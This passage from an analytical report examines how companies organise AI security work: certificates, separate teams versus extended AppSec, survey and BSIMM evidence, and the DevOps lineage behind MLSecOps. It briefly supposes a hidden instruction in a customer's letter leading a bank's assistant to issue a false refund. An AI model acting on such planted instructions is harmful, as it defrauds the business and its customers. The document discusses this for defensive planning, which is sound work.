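Two professional bodies offer certificates. One of them, ISACA, launched its Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certificate in August 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *ISACA Launches AAISM AI Security Certification* (2025). Only people who already hold a CISM or CISSP certificate are eligible, according to ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* lists the content as 31% governance, 31% risk management and 38% technologies and controls. The 22 supporting tasks include keeping an inventory of AI assets, designing tests and handling incidents, but the certificate is mainly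 for managers who oversee this work.

CompTIA's SecAI+, launched in February 2026, is more technical. CompTIA recommends three to four years of IT experience, including at least two in hands-on security. Securing AI systems makes up 40% of the exam, and using AI for security work makes up 24%. The certificate covers two of the jobs that employers advertise under similar titles, and an employer cannot tell from a pass which one the candidate is better at.

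CompTIA's exam objectives list ten AI-related roles, including AI security architect and AI risk analyst, but not AI application security engineer. The exam lasts 60 minutes and has up to 60 questions, some of them practical, which leaves little time to test whether a candidate could review a product like the support-ticket agent from start to finish.

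## Is a separate team better than extending the existing security team?

A company with people who can review AI products could give them their own department, with its own manager and budget, or add them to the AppSec team and train their colleagues. It could also form a named group of AI specialists within AppSec, which would still count as a dedicated team. The disagreement is mostly about how separate the specialists should be from the people who already secure the company's software.

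### The case for separation

Support for AI security specialists is easier to find than support for a separate department. In its white paper, Microsoft advises companies to form a dedicated but cross-functional AI security team, and Snyk promotes a specialist role. A brief search found no source that argues for moving AI security out of the existing security function altogether.

One argument for a separate team is that few people understand both security and models. If a company has three such people and 20 product groups, assigning each to one group leaves 17 without help. A shared team can send them wherever the risk is highest, and they can learn from each other's cases, as Nvidia's red team reported. SC Media would reply that the existing security groups already have most of the skills and mainly need coordination. AppSec is also a shared team, so it could pool the three specialists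 just as well.

A separate team also makes somebody responsible for AI security, and some of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had no such person. A CISO could instead make the head of AppSec responsible, without a reorganisation. But if AppSec already has many urgent flaws to fix, it may keep putting off AI work. A separate budget would protect time for that work, although a CISO can also reserve money for it within AppSec.

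The third argument for a separate team is that testers should be independent of the product they test, as in Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle. This is a good reason not to let a product manager control the testers' pay and promotion, but a weaker reason to move them out of AppSec, which is normally independent of the product already. A separate AI team would also lack independence if it tested chatbot filters it had designed.

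### The case for extending the existing team

Microsoft's red team found that many failures in AI products are ordinary security flaws, and AppSec teams already know how to deal with those. Black Duck, the software security company that publishes the BSIMM studies, is the clearest supporter of extending the existing team. Its *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) covers 111 organisations, and the company says the leading ones are bringing AI under their existing programmes through design reviews, policy checks and risk assessments. This finding is mainly about software that developers write with AI help, which is close to AppSec's usual work. It also doesn't show whether the approach made these organisations safer.

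Supporters of a separate team can reply that a good general security programme does not automatically cover AI. In the previous edition, which covered 121 organisations, Black Duck reported that most participants had not yet worked out how attackers could reach their AI systems. About 30% more participants than a year earlier were using research groups to develop new attack methods, so some specialist work was growing inside these programmes.

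Another objection is that a new team can become another silo and adds one more group to coordinate. Suppose a hidden instruction in a customer's letter makes a bank's assistant issue a false refund. The AI team might call this a fault in the refund service, while AppSec calls it prompt injection and waits for the AI team to act. The company could reduce the problem by having AppSec run every review and call in the AI specialists when a product contains a model. This keeps one queue and one release decision, so it gives up much of the separation.

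Developers may also stop regarding AI security as their job. Weir, Migues and Williams, in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, recommend leaving the technical work to development teams, supported by security champions. The central group would concentrate on company-wide matters such as standards and training new staff. In *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), an interview study, one participant said that fast-moving development teams could easily fit security in by delegating it to security teams. The study also describes a champion within a development team who reviewed code and was the first person developers asked about security.

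Some evidence suggests that central specialists do not displace developers' own security work. Weir and colleagues found that both security groups' work for developers and developers' own security work increased in the years before 2020, although they had expected the first to fall as the second grew. Developers could just as easily treat AppSec as the owner of all security work, so the objection applies to both options. It matters more whether the specialists advise and test, or take over the building of controls.

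### CISOs' ratings of risk and confidence

IANS and Artico Search's survey of 113 CISOs is relevant, but only indirectly. Lagonsin reports that CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes. Confidence about managing AI risk over the next two years depended more on the wider organisation:

| What the CISO reported | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
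|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| Ownership of AI governance is clear | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

The five gaps range from 31 to 34 percentage points, which is too close for the survey to show which factor matters most. If the respondents had split evenly into optimists and pessimists, a 32-point gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

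IANS published the results as *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026), but that title overstates them. The survey measured how much risk CISOs thought they faced, which can differ greatly from how easily somebody could attack their systems. For example, two banks' assistants could have the same serious flaw. The first bank has a policy and a filter but has never tested its assistant, and its CISO rates the risk at 3. The second bank's new AI security team finds the flaw in its first week, and its CISO rates the risk at 8. The second bank is in the better position because it can now fix the flaw. A good new team could therefore raise perceived risk.

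The link between maturity and low perceived risk also has several possible causes. The same person supplied both ratings, so a confident CISO might score the programme high and the risk low. A company with two simple chatbots may both face little risk and find it easy to build a mature programme. Even if mature programmes do reduce risk, the published results do not compare separate teams with extended ones, and an AppSec team could also run a mature programme.

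The findings on confidence do not show that either structure is better. A new department might bring clear ownership, a budget and more staff, but a CISO could give the same things to the existing AppSec team. The optimistic CISOs were also making a forecast, which cannot be checked until 2028.

### Evidence from earlier security groups

Software security went through a similar change when companies set up specialist groups for it. The BSIMM studies contain the largest set of records on those groups. Assessors interview about 20 people at a company and record which activities on a standard list the company carries out. The list had 121 activities in 2020. *Infiltrating Security into Development*, by Weir, Migues and colleagues, used 322 of these assessments, covering 211 companies and about 675,000 developers.

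The records have two large gaps on this question. Companies needed a software security group to take part, so the records include none without one for comparison. The score also counts activities, and a company can carry out many of them and still suffer a breach.

Among the companies studied in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, those with more security specialists tended to carry out more security activities. Weir and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the number of activities carried out by the security group and the combined number of its members and champions. For the central group alone, the correlation was 0.56. They say the first correlation explains 69% of the variation, but the correct share is its square, or about 48%.

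Company size probably accounts for part of this. The number of developers correlated with activities (0.49), and large companies tend to have more specialists. The number of developers per central specialist had almost no relation to activities (−0.14). The result therefore doesn't show that a company of a given size would do better by hiring more specialists.

The findings on security champions have similar problems. Freeman (2023), in *BSIMM14*, wrote that a champions programme has a "measurable impact" on scores, which were 25% higher on average at companies with one. But the full report, Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), cautions that there is not enough data to tell cause from effect, because older programmes tend to have both higher scores and champions. In one passage, it reports that over 80% of the highest-scoring group of companies had champions, against 20% of the lowest, but in another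 the figures are 88% and 38%. Part of the link may be automatic, because the 2020 list of activities included creating and training a group of champions, so a company could earn points just for having the programme.

Studies of flaws in software packages come closer to measuring security, but their results conflict. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that packages with more good security practices had more reported vulnerabilities. This could be because people look harder for flaws in well-run projects and report what they find. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) found that in npm, a large collection of JavaScript software, packages with higher scores for security practices had fewer open vulnerabilities and faster updates. Both studies measured practices such as code review, not how companies organise their staff.

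The best evidence on actual breaches comes from universities. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020) studied 504 US higher education institutions in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*. According to the business school where they did the research (Maryland Smith, 2020), institutions with centralised IT decisions had fewer breaches over four years, and the benefit appeared larger at those with many different systems and suppliers. A company where each department buys its own AI tools fits that description.

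This is a reason to give one central group authority over AI security instead of leaving each product team to decide. It does not favour a new department over AppSec, because either could be that central group. An earlier version of the research, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), also found fewer breaches at universities that outsourced their information security, after correcting for differences between universities that chose to outsource and those that did not. If outside specialists can help, expertise may matter more than where the specialists sit in the organisation.

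Research on healthcare organisations supports investing in security early. Weir and colleagues cite work by Kwon and Johnson on 2,386 such organisations, in which security investments made before an incident were associated with fewer later failures than investments made after one. They also cite a theoretical model by Barth and colleagues in which a defender who learns from past attacks can do about as well as one who prepares in advance. The healthcare result is probably the better guide for AI security, because few companies have seen attacks on their AI systems that they could learn from. But a company can invest early either by training its existing AppSec staff or by founding a separate team.

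Small changes to existing teams may also help. Weir, Blair and colleagues report that a programme taking less than two days of a facilitator's time and half a day of a development team's can significantly improve the team's security. Their case study covers one commercial team, so it is weak evidence for a large company, but it suggests trying short training before a costly reorganisation.

This evidence moderately supports central authority and specialist knowledge, but it offers very little guidance on whether AI specialists should have a team separate from AppSec. It also predates most AI agents. Specialists could be more valuable for AI than they were for ordinary software security because models need repeated testing, but nobody has measured the difference.

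### When each choice makes sense

The conditions in this table follow from the arguments above, and a brief search found no study that had tested them.

| Condition | Favours extending AppSec | Favours a separate team |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI products | A few, with limited powers | Dozens, or several agents that can move money or change records |
| Source of the models | Mostly outside providers | Trained or heavily adapted inside the company |
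| Regulation | Existing security reviews satisfy the regulator | The regulator expects separate testing of models |
| Size of the AppSec team | Too small to divide | Large enough to keep up with ordinary flaws without the AI specialists |

The number of AI products matters because a separate team needs enough work for its specialists. Suppose each product takes 25 days of specialist time a year and an engineer has 200 days available. Four products would take half of one engineer's time, and that engineer would fit more naturally in the AppSec team, while forty products would occupy five engineers, enough for a team with its own manager. Agents with wide powers need more time per product, so a company with many of them could justify a separate team with fewer products.

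Companies that train their own models take on work that AppSec rarely does, such as checking labelled data for poisoning. According to IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), formal AI frameworks such as NIST's help sophisticated companies that control their own models, but many CISOs elsewhere find them too bulky or too vague. Nearly 80% of organisations were planning to use several AI suppliers, each with its own security controls and ways of handling data. Vendor-risk staff already compare suppliers, so this work doesn't need a new department.

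Regulation is a weaker reason to create a separate team than it may seem. A regulator may want a named person to answer for AI systems, but that person can work in AppSec. Even in the highly regulated sectors that SandboxAQ surveyed, few companies had a dedicated AI security team.

A large company that buys most of its models would probably be safer starting with a small named group of AI specialists inside AppSec, with its own budget and direct access to the CISO. This keeps ordinary flaws and attacks on models in the same review. It is also easier to reverse than a new department, which helps while the field is changing quickly. Jake Williams, an adviser quoted in IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, expects the right security tool in 18 months to look unlike anything now on sale. The company could separate the group later if it starts training its own models or if AI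 reviews keep losing priority to other AppSec work.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers have called for better evidence for years. *A Security Practices Evaluation Framework* notes that there is limited published evidence on whether security practices work. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), an interview study in Germany, still lists the effectiveness of particular measures as a subject for future research.

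A useful study would randomly assign AI products to two arrangements, by division, across several large companies with many divisions. All products in a division would get the same arrangement, because colleagues there would share what they learned. In half of the divisions, a separate AI security team would review the products. In the other half, AppSec would review them after receiving the same number of extra staff and the same training and budget. Without equal resources, any difference in security might only reflect a difference in spending.

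The main measure should be whether outside testers can carry out a serious attack on each product within a fixed number of days. The testers should not know which team reviewed the product. Other measures would cover the possible costs and side effects of each arrangement:

- the share of deliberately planted flaws that reviewers find before release, with ordinary flaws and attacks on models counted separately
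- the time from discovery of a serious flaw to a tested fix
- losses from real incidents over at least two years
- delays to product releases
- how often developers write their own threat models, which would show whether they still regard security as their job

Raw counts of reported vulnerabilities would be a poor measure because a better team may find more of them. The researchers should also record how many security champions each division has. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) recommends comparing departments by the density of champions, which is more informative than whether they have any.

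The study would have to be large. If testers succeeded against 40% of products under one arrangement and 25% under the other, researchers would need about 150 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Products in the same division also tend to resemble each other. With ten products per division and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the total would rise from about 300 to about 430, in 44 divisions.

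If companies refused to assign divisions at random, researchers could compare companies that create a separate team with similar companies that spend the same amount on extending AppSec, testing both groups before and after the change. The matching would have to account for recent incidents, because a company may create a team just after an unusually bad year, and the following year would probably be better even if the team did nothing.

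## Does the DevOps lineage explain the new specialism?

Promoters of MLSecOps often argue that MLOps will need security and become MLSecOps, just as DevOps needed security and became DevSecOps. OpenSSF says the industry is at a "similar inflection point" to the one that produced DevSecOps. If this analogy is meant to explain why companies hire AI security specialists, it must include a claim about what causes the hiring, and that claim can be checked.

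### The argument

Put as a causal argument, the lineage runs as follows:

1. Automated delivery lets developers release software much more often.
2. A security check at the end of each release then holds up the work, or developers skip it.
3. The company moves checks and security duties into its developer teams.
4. Those teams cannot each build testing tools, write standards and solve unusual problems, so the company employs specialists to do this for all of them.

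Once MLOps has automated the delivery of models, the same process should produce specialists in AI security.

To illustrate the bottleneck in step 2, suppose a final review takes one person three days. A product with four releases a year needs 12 days of review, but one with weekly releases needs 156, so one reviewer could not cover two products with weekly releases.

Survey evidence suggests the bottleneck is real. For Palo Alto Networks' *State of Cloud Security Report 2025*, a research firm questioned more than 2,800 people in ten countries in autumn 2025. About 53% said their organisation released new or updated code at least weekly, and 41% said security delayed major releases every time or most times. Palo Alto Networks sells security products that promise to reduce such delays. The result also complicates the DevOps explanation, because DevSecOps was supposed to have removed this bottleneck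 years earlier.

### How shared responsibility can require a separate team

If security is everyone's responsibility, a dedicated team can look like a step backwards. The same dispute arose when companies began to create "DevOps teams". Continuous Delivery's *There's No Such Thing as a "Devops Team"* (2012) argued that a new team between developers and operations staff was a poor way to remove the barrier between them. It gave the example of a company that set up a quality assurance division because its product had too many bugs. The number of bugs went up, as developers felt that quality was no longer their job and rushed features to the testers.

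A team in the middle can also stop people learning from their mistakes. In *What's Lost With a DevOps Team*, Nygard (2016) describes an operator who notices an ambiguous log message but cannot change the source code. The fault is too small to justify a formal request, so nobody corrects it. An AI security analyst who sees that a chatbot's instructions are confusing but is not allowed to edit them would be in the same position.

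The 2012 essay nevertheless accepted one kind of DevOps team. That team builds a platform on which developers can set up and release their own software, supplies tools and coaches their users, but is not responsible for the products. An AI security team could work the same way. It might build prompt injection tests that run whenever a developer changes a chatbot's instructions, while the chatbot's developers remain responsible for fixing what the tests find. If the team ran every test by hand on request, it would become a final checkpoint again.

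This mostly resolves the conflict, since "everyone" can be responsible for secure products while a few people are responsible for the tools and standards. But it only explains why a company needs security specialists, and many companies already had some in AppSec. Explaining the need for *AI* security specialists requires a further premise, such as that AppSec staff lack the necessary knowledge or time, and the speed of delivery doesn't establish one.

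Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle raises another difficulty, because it divided security work in this way five years before anyone used the word DevOps, when Windows did not have weekly releases. The central team was small compared with the number of developers, which was reason enough to share the work. The number of products may therefore matter more than the speed of delivery.

### Which earlier teams lasted

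DevOps teams became less common after 2018, at least in name. In the *2021 State of DevOps Report* by Puppet, which sells automation software, the share of survey respondents who called their own team a DevOps team rose from 16% in 2014 to 29% in 2018, then fell to 21% in 2021. Puppet thought the name confused people because it could mean a team that built products, ran infrastructure, supplied tools or promoted good practice. "AI security" has a similar problem, as GitLab's product group shows.

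Some of the decline may be due to relabelling. Puppet suggested that former DevOps teams might now call themselves site reliability engineers, a title that had become fashionable and better paid. The share of respondents with the title "system administrator" fell from 38% to 3% between 2014 and 2021, although organisations still needed people to run servers.

Platform teams have done much better. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks advised against separate DevOps teams in July 2014 (*Separate DevOps team*). By November 2015 it accepted a "Delivery Engineering" team for companies that needed to invest heavily in tools, provided the team did not act as a helpdesk. *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, from Google Cloud's DORA research programme, reported that 76% of organisations had at least one dedicated platform team. Puppet found that only 4% of respondents worked in platform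 engineering in 2021, but that figure counts people rather than organisations, so comparing it with the 76% does not measure growth.

DevSecOps engineers are harder to track because the BSIMM studies count everyone in a company's software security group together. Those groups have lasted, and their size relative to the number of developers was about the same in the 2013 and 2019 editions, even though automated scanning improved over those six years. The participating companies changed between editions, so the stable ratio may hide both increases and decreases.

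Neither source discussed here shows that general security staff absorbed **cloud security teams**, although this is sometimes given as an example of a specialism being absorbed. Singh (2026), in *Cloud Security Evolution*, says that organisations traditionally left cloud security to dedicated cloud teams and that security teams are increasingly taking it over. She works in marketing for the security company Darktrace and gives no figures for the shift. Her "dedicated cloud teams" may also have been the people who ran the cloud systems, in which case the work moved towards security specialists rather than away from them. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 89% of organisations said cloud and application security should be integrated with the security operations centre, the group that monitors for attacks. That is an opinion about what should happen, and a company can integrate its monitoring while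 keeping its cloud specialists.

SaaS security teams protect software that a company rents over the internet, such as an online payroll service. Security Today's *Survey* (2024) reports that 57% of respondents had a SaaS security team of at least two full-time employees, and another 13% had one full-time employee. Adaptive Shield, which sells SaaS security, paid for the survey, so the true share may be lower. The customer does not build or release this software, so faster delivery on its own side cannot have created these teams, which means a specialism can form around a technology without DevOps.

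The teams that lasted seem to be those that provided something other teams could not easily produce themselves, such as a shared platform or scarce expertise. DevOps teams that only passed work between two groups had less to offer once those groups worked together directly. An AI security team that builds tests and handles difficult cases therefore has better prospects than one that approves other people's releases, though this conclusion rests on only five imperfectly documented precedents.

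### Testing the lineage

#### Specialists should appear after ML delivery is automated

The early red teams contradict the simplest version of this prediction. Microsoft and Facebook were attacking their own AI systems by 2018 or 2019, several years before the terms SecMLOps and MLSecOps came into use.

A defender of the DevOps lineage can reply that the practices existed before their names. The term MLOps may date from 2015, and large technology companies probably automated parts of their model delivery before most others did. If the lineage explanation is right, each company should have automated its model delivery before it formed its AI security team, but nobody seems to have collected those dates.

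The companies' own accounts don't much support this version either. Neither Facebook nor Google cited reviews that delayed releases as a reason for forming a team. Microsoft comes closer, because its red team automated its tests as the number of products grew. That resembles step 4, but the team already existed by then.

A company that pays for access to a model has no training pipeline to automate. If such companies also hire AI security specialists, MLOps cannot be the reason, although the ordinary DevOps pipeline for the rest of the product might be.

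#### They should come largely from AppSec

Recent job adverts fit this prediction quite well, because employers seem to prefer security engineers who have learned about models. The early red teams fit it less well, as some of their members were researchers or data scientists. Adverts also do not show whom employers hire, so a better test would use the previous job titles of people who now work in AI security.

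#### They should become fewer as tools mature

It is too early to test this, since few companies have AI-specific security tools. The precedents conflict. DevOps teams declined, software security groups held steady, and platform teams are now common even though their job is to automate work. Snyk expects AI security engineers to become as common as application and cloud security engineers, but it sells them tools and training.

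The prediction also needs to distinguish the total number of specialists from the number per product. Suppose a company has five specialists for 20 AI products and, three years later, eight specialists for 80. The team has grown by 60%, but the number of specialists per product has fallen from 0.25 to 0.1. Growing use of AI could explain the larger team, and better tools could explain the lower ratio. Counting only staff would make the DevOps lineage look like the wrong explanation when it might be right.

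### New problems and competition for the work

A simpler explanation is that AI created security problems that existing staff did not know how to solve. The Cloud Security Alliance lists data poisoning, backdoors and attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's answers, and says most IT professionals have never encountered this class of threat. If that is the cause, specialist teams should appear first at companies that build unusual AI systems, however often those companies release software. The teams should include people who understand models, and should remain until the problems are solved.

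The early red teams match this pattern better than the lineage. But the Alliance's list also includes a problem that an ordinary identity and access team would recognise. A user with few rights in the data versioning system but many in the delivery pipeline can use the pipeline to get around the versioning system's limits. New problems explain why somebody needs new knowledge, but they are much less useful for explaining who gets the job.

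In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott theorised that occupations compete for control of work, and that new technology can create work that no occupation controls yet. *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, his earlier comparison of American and English lawyers, developed the idea and criticised previous research for studying how professions were organised while ignoring the work they did.

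Abbott argues that professions expand through abstract knowledge, because only such knowledge lets an occupation redefine its problems and "seize new problems" (quoted in Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study*, 2008). When professions compete for work, one may take it from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or the two may agree to divide it, as lawyers and accountants have (*The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book of the same name).

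Prompt injection shows how this could work in AI security. An AppSec engineer can describe it as untrusted input, a problem the profession has dealt with for decades. A machine learning researcher can describe it as a lack of model robustness, and a compliance officer can call it a risk that needs an owner. Each description makes the speaker's own profession seem the natural one to handle it. The NCSC's warning that prompt injection is not like SQL injection counts against AppSec's claim to the problem, which rests partly on that comparison.

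Abbott's theory predicts arguments about definitions, rival qualifications and unclear ownership, all of which are widespread in AI security. Depending on the survey, the most common owner is the security team, the CIO or several teams together. ISACA offers its AI security certificate only to people who already hold a security certificate, which keeps the new credential within the established profession. SC Media's proposal to divide AI risks among policy, identity, AppSec and fraud staff would be a negotiated settlement like the one between lawyers and accountants.

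The theory can accommodate almost any result, because whether AppSec or a new profession takes over the work, the quality of AppSec's abstractions can be used to explain the outcome. Testing it properly would require predicting which group will take over which tasks. One reasonable prediction is that AppSec will keep responsibility for permissions, packages and application design, where its knowledge transfers easily, and that model specialists will keep responsibility for poisoning and backdoors.

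### Imitation and regulation

Companies may also form AI security teams because other companies have them. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar, and described three processes:

- **Coercive:** an organisation responds to pressure from governments or from others it depends on.
- **Mimetic:** it copies organisations that seem successful, particularly when it is unsure what to do.
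- **Normative:** its professional staff bring in the ideas they share with colleagues elsewhere.

Companies may tend to copy one another in AI security, because the technology is uncertain and few of them can measure whether their defences work. A bank's directors might read about Google's AI red team and ask why the bank has none. If this happens often, later teams should resemble the well-known ones even at companies with different risks. For example, a retailer with two simple chatbots might set up a red team modelled on Google's, although the retailer trains no models and its agents cannot move money.

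So far the evidence for widespread copying is weak. Most larger companies probably have no dedicated team, and the known teams differ considerably in where they sit in the organisation and what they do. JPMorganChase asks for experience with tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT in its advert, but companies may use the same tool simply because it is useful. Copying could become more important once there is a standard form to copy.

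Regulation is a more direct pressure. Swanson said planned European and Canadian laws and a White House order created an "imminent and urgent need" to manage regulatory risk in AI. Snyk similarly argues that companies need people who can turn legal requirements into technical controls. If regulation were the main cause, dedicated teams should be most common in regulated sectors and appear shortly before legal deadlines. SandboxAQ's low figure for dedicated teams counts against this explanation because it came from highly regulated sectors. The first red teams also formed before the rules that Swanson cited.

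Companies may overestimate how much separation a regulator requires. In 2012, Continuous Delivery criticised managers for keeping teams apart on the grounds of segregation of duties, the rule that one person may not both make and approve a change. It argued that the US Sarbanes-Oxley law on company accounts did not require such segregation. The security standard for payment cards did, but the online marketplace Etsy had met it while still letting its teams work together. The essay also described a European manufacturer whose developers filled in a seven-tab spreadsheet for a manager in another country, who had to approve the change without understanding the spreadsheet. An AI governance committee could easily end up approving changes based on documents it does not understand.

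Customer demands may also matter, especially for companies that sell AI products to banks or hospitals. Snyk says customers need to know that AI systems are trustworthy, but offers no evidence that customers' questions have led any company to create a team. Dated security questionnaires from large buyers would be a good place to look for such evidence.

### Vendors

Vendors have an interest in the specialism, since a company with an AI security engineer has someone to ask for, choose and operate AI security products. Protect AI and Snyk both sell products for the work they have promoted. Snyk also advises companies to give AI security its own mandate and measures of success.

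Vendors did not invent the work, however. The first AI red teams were already more than five years old when Snyk wrote in February 2026 that the discipline "didn't exist five years ago". Amazon was advertising for an AI security engineer in AppSec by January 2025, months before Snyk predicted that every Fortune 500 company would employ one.

They probably have more influence on how urgent the work seems. Palo Alto Networks' *Where Cloud Security Stands Today and Where AI Breaks It* (2025) reports that 99% of organisations had suffered at least one attack on their AI systems in the past year. Only 75% of those surveyed ran AI in production, so about a quarter must have counted attacks on something else, perhaps coding assistants or systems still in testing. In Grosse and colleagues' earlier survey, very few practitioners described an attack on a model. AI use had grown enormously by 2025,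 but the 99% figure alone probably makes it easier for a CISO to ask for staff than the underlying evidence justifies.

### Cause or story

Different explanations suit different parts of the pattern:

| Part of the pattern | Best explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI red teams by 2018 or 2019 | New technical problems | The companies may not have published all their reasons |
| Central specialists who supply tools and standards to developers | The lineage, or simply too many products for a small team | Microsoft worked this way before DevOps |
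| Adverts that favour security engineers over machine learning researchers | The lineage and competition between occupations | Adverts do not show who gets the job |
| Disagreement about who owns AI security | Competition between occupations | Survey wording also produces disagreement |
| The names MLSecOps and "AI security engineer" | Vendors and industry bodies | Employers used similar job titles independently |
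| Similar teams at companies with different risks | Imitation | Little sign of it yet |

The DevOps lineage is most useful for explaining how AI security work is organised. By the time companies began to secure AI products, many already had delivery pipelines with automatic checks, AppSec staff who advised developers, and some security champions, so a model scanner or a prompt injection test was a natural addition. Without DevSecOps, a company might have relied more on a long review before each release.

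The DevOps lineage is a much worse explanation of why the specialists exist. Models would still be open to poisoning, and language models would still follow instructions hidden in documents, if nobody had ever automated software delivery. Even OpenSSF gives reasons other than release speed for starting its own AI working group. The use of language models had grown very quickly, and its members expected developers to need information on how to secure them. They also saw data scientists with little security training doing more of the development.

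Much of the lineage is therefore a story told afterwards. Swanson's article and OpenSSF's guide appeared several years after the first AI red teams, and both used DevSecOps to present an unfamiliar practice as the next step in a familiar one. The comparison can still be useful for teaching, because a developer who already scans packages for known flaws will quickly see why a downloaded model file needs checking too.

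The DevOps story can also become a cause if managers act on it. A CISO who reads OpenSSF's guide may hire product security engineers for machine learning because DevSecOps had them, even if the company's models change only once a year. Internal requests to create AI security posts could distinguish between the explanations. If they mainly describe reviews that delayed releases, the lineage was a cause. Requests that describe a successful attack, or a test that nobody in AppSec knew how to run, would support the technical explanation. If they mainly cite a vendor's job description or a competitor's new team, the company was following the DevOps story or copying other companies.
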